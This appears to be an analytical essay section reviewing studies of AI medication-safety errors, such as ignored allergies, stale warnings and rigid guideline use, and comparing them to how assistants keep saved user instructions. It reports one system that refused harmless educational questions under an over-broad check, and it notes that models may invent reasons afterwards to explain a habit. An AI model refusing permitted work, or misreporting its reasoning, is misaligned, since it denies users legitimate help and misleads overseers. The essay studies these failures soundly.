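AI systems that recommend medicines have to follow the contraindications in a patient's record and resist habits learned from text about typical patients. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on choosing medicines for 584 real hospital patients. The options included drugs that a small detail in the patient's record ruled out. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy.

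The researchers then took 137 cases in which two of Google's Gemini Flash models had violated a recorded allergy, and repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt. That corrected 117 of them. The list had already been in the context, so failures of storage or retrieval hadn't caused the violations. A reminder had a similar effect in PrefEval.

Khosravi and colleagues tested whether models use the patient's details at all. They wrote 5,001 invented prescriptions, each with a patient profile, and asked models whether each prescription was safe. Removing the profile hardly changed the accuracy of models without special training. Trained models did much better, and those trained with profiles beat those trained without them by 12 to 20 percentage points.

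One training method had the model write out its own check, category by category, with the evidence before each verdict. This cut the share of unsafe prescriptions that Qwen3-14B missed from 16.8% to 4.0%, and the share of safe ones it wrongly flagged from 15.0% to 7.2%. Supplying a finished check in the prompt didn't reduce false alarms in the same way. The profiles were tidy tables of 20 fields, and medical students reviewed only about a tenth of the cases, so results on real records would probably be worse.

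Models also make the opposite error of keeping a warning that no longer applies. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one fact about a patient, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, so that a safety rule started or stopped applying. All 28 models did worse on these altered questions, with average accuracy falling from 63.6% on ordinary questions to 45.1%. The table shows four of the models.

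| Model | Correct when the rule applied | Correct when it didn't | Both questions in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |

The models often mentioned the changed fact in their written reasoning but still gave the old warning in their answer. MemPABench found a similar gap when models chose *Terse* and then wrote at length. Part of the drop may come from the format, because the right answer was often "None of the above" when a rule stopped applying, and earlier research had found that models are bad at choosing that option. In one study, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% when researchers made it the correct answer.

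*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites that study and uses real records instead of exam questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed the medicines of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician checked its work. The model detected that something was wrong in all 206 patients who had a problem, but it got everything right, including what to do, in only 46.9% of the 277.

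Of the 178 failures, 25 were factual errors and 49 came from applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty had stopped taking four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. For a frail patient near the end of life, comfort can matter more than meeting every guideline, and the clinician judged the advice inappropriate.

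The model may have lacked the information it needed. The records contained only coded entries and no doctors' notes, so they could show that she had stopped the medicines but not why. A missing drug with no explanation looks like an oversight, which is a good reason for NHS England's rule about recording the nature of the problem. The clinician also saw the model's answers before judging them, which probably made the scores too generous. The clinician estimated that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm.

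A strong preference for guidelines can also push treatment in the wrong direction. *Position* (2026) describes a heart patient whose doctor had succeeded by reducing the number of pills. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions from published research, recommended raising the dose of a diuretic. It had missed a prescribing cascade, in which one drug treats the side effects of another. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the problem.

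A compulsory check helps only if it runs in the right place. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system that had to compare drugs with the patient's condition before writing documents such as patient leaflets. Extending the check to every task lowered the system's score by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50, because the system refused harmless educational questions that mentioned a drug. The extended check recreated the problem of too many alerts, but the software acted on every alert.

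### What carries over to saved instructions

AI assistants could borrow four of these practices:

| In medicine | In an assistant |
|---|---|
| An entry with substance, reaction, severity, source and certainty | A note with the rule, its scope, the reason, the date and who wrote it |
| A check when the doctor places the order | A check of the draft answer, or a repeat of the relevant note just before writing |
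| A recorded reason for each override | A brief explanation when the assistant departs from an important note |
| Allergies entered once, refusals reviewed each year | Allergies kept until the user changes them, tastes confirmed from time to time |

Structured notes would prevent some of the failures described earlier. A scope field might have led the agent that saved "Just proceed" to add "when deleting to-do files". An author field would separate what the user asked for from what the model guessed. Periodic review would avoid the losses caused by automatic deletion.

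The second practice is the best supported, because repeating the allergy list worked in *RxEval*. But hospital software checks a named drug against a list, and much of what an assistant writes involves no equally clear action to check. For rules that code can't check, such as those about tone, a model has to judge the reply. If the same model also wrote it, the check lacks the independence that hospital software has from the doctor.

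A more basic limit of the comparison is that a contraindication is a claim about the patient's body, which a doctor can test, for example by using an oral challenge to check a penicillin allergy label. No test could show that a user is wrong to dislike bullet points, so an assistant can't justify ignoring a style rule the way a doctor justifies overriding a false allergy alert. If the assistant suspects that the rule is out of date, it has to ask the user, which is much easier than arranging a medical test.

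The closest medical counterpart to a preference is a patient's refusal of treatment. The doctor may think the patient is mistaken and say so, but still records the decision and revisits it at the next review. Some notes contain both a fact and a preference. For example, a user might write that their doctor has prescribed late nights for insomnia and ask the assistant not to mention bedtime. The assistant can't confirm the diagnosis, but it doesn't need to, because the user would be entitled to make the same request without one.

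Doctors also know the patient and answer for their overrides. They can lose their licence, and a court can examine the reasons they recorded, although they pick many of those reasons quickly from a menu. A model loses nothing if its reason is bad, and it may make up the reason afterwards to explain a habit. A log of its explanations would be useful mainly to the company, which can compare them with what the model did across thousands of conversations. The model therefore has a weaker claim than a doctor to decide when a documented exception doesn't count.
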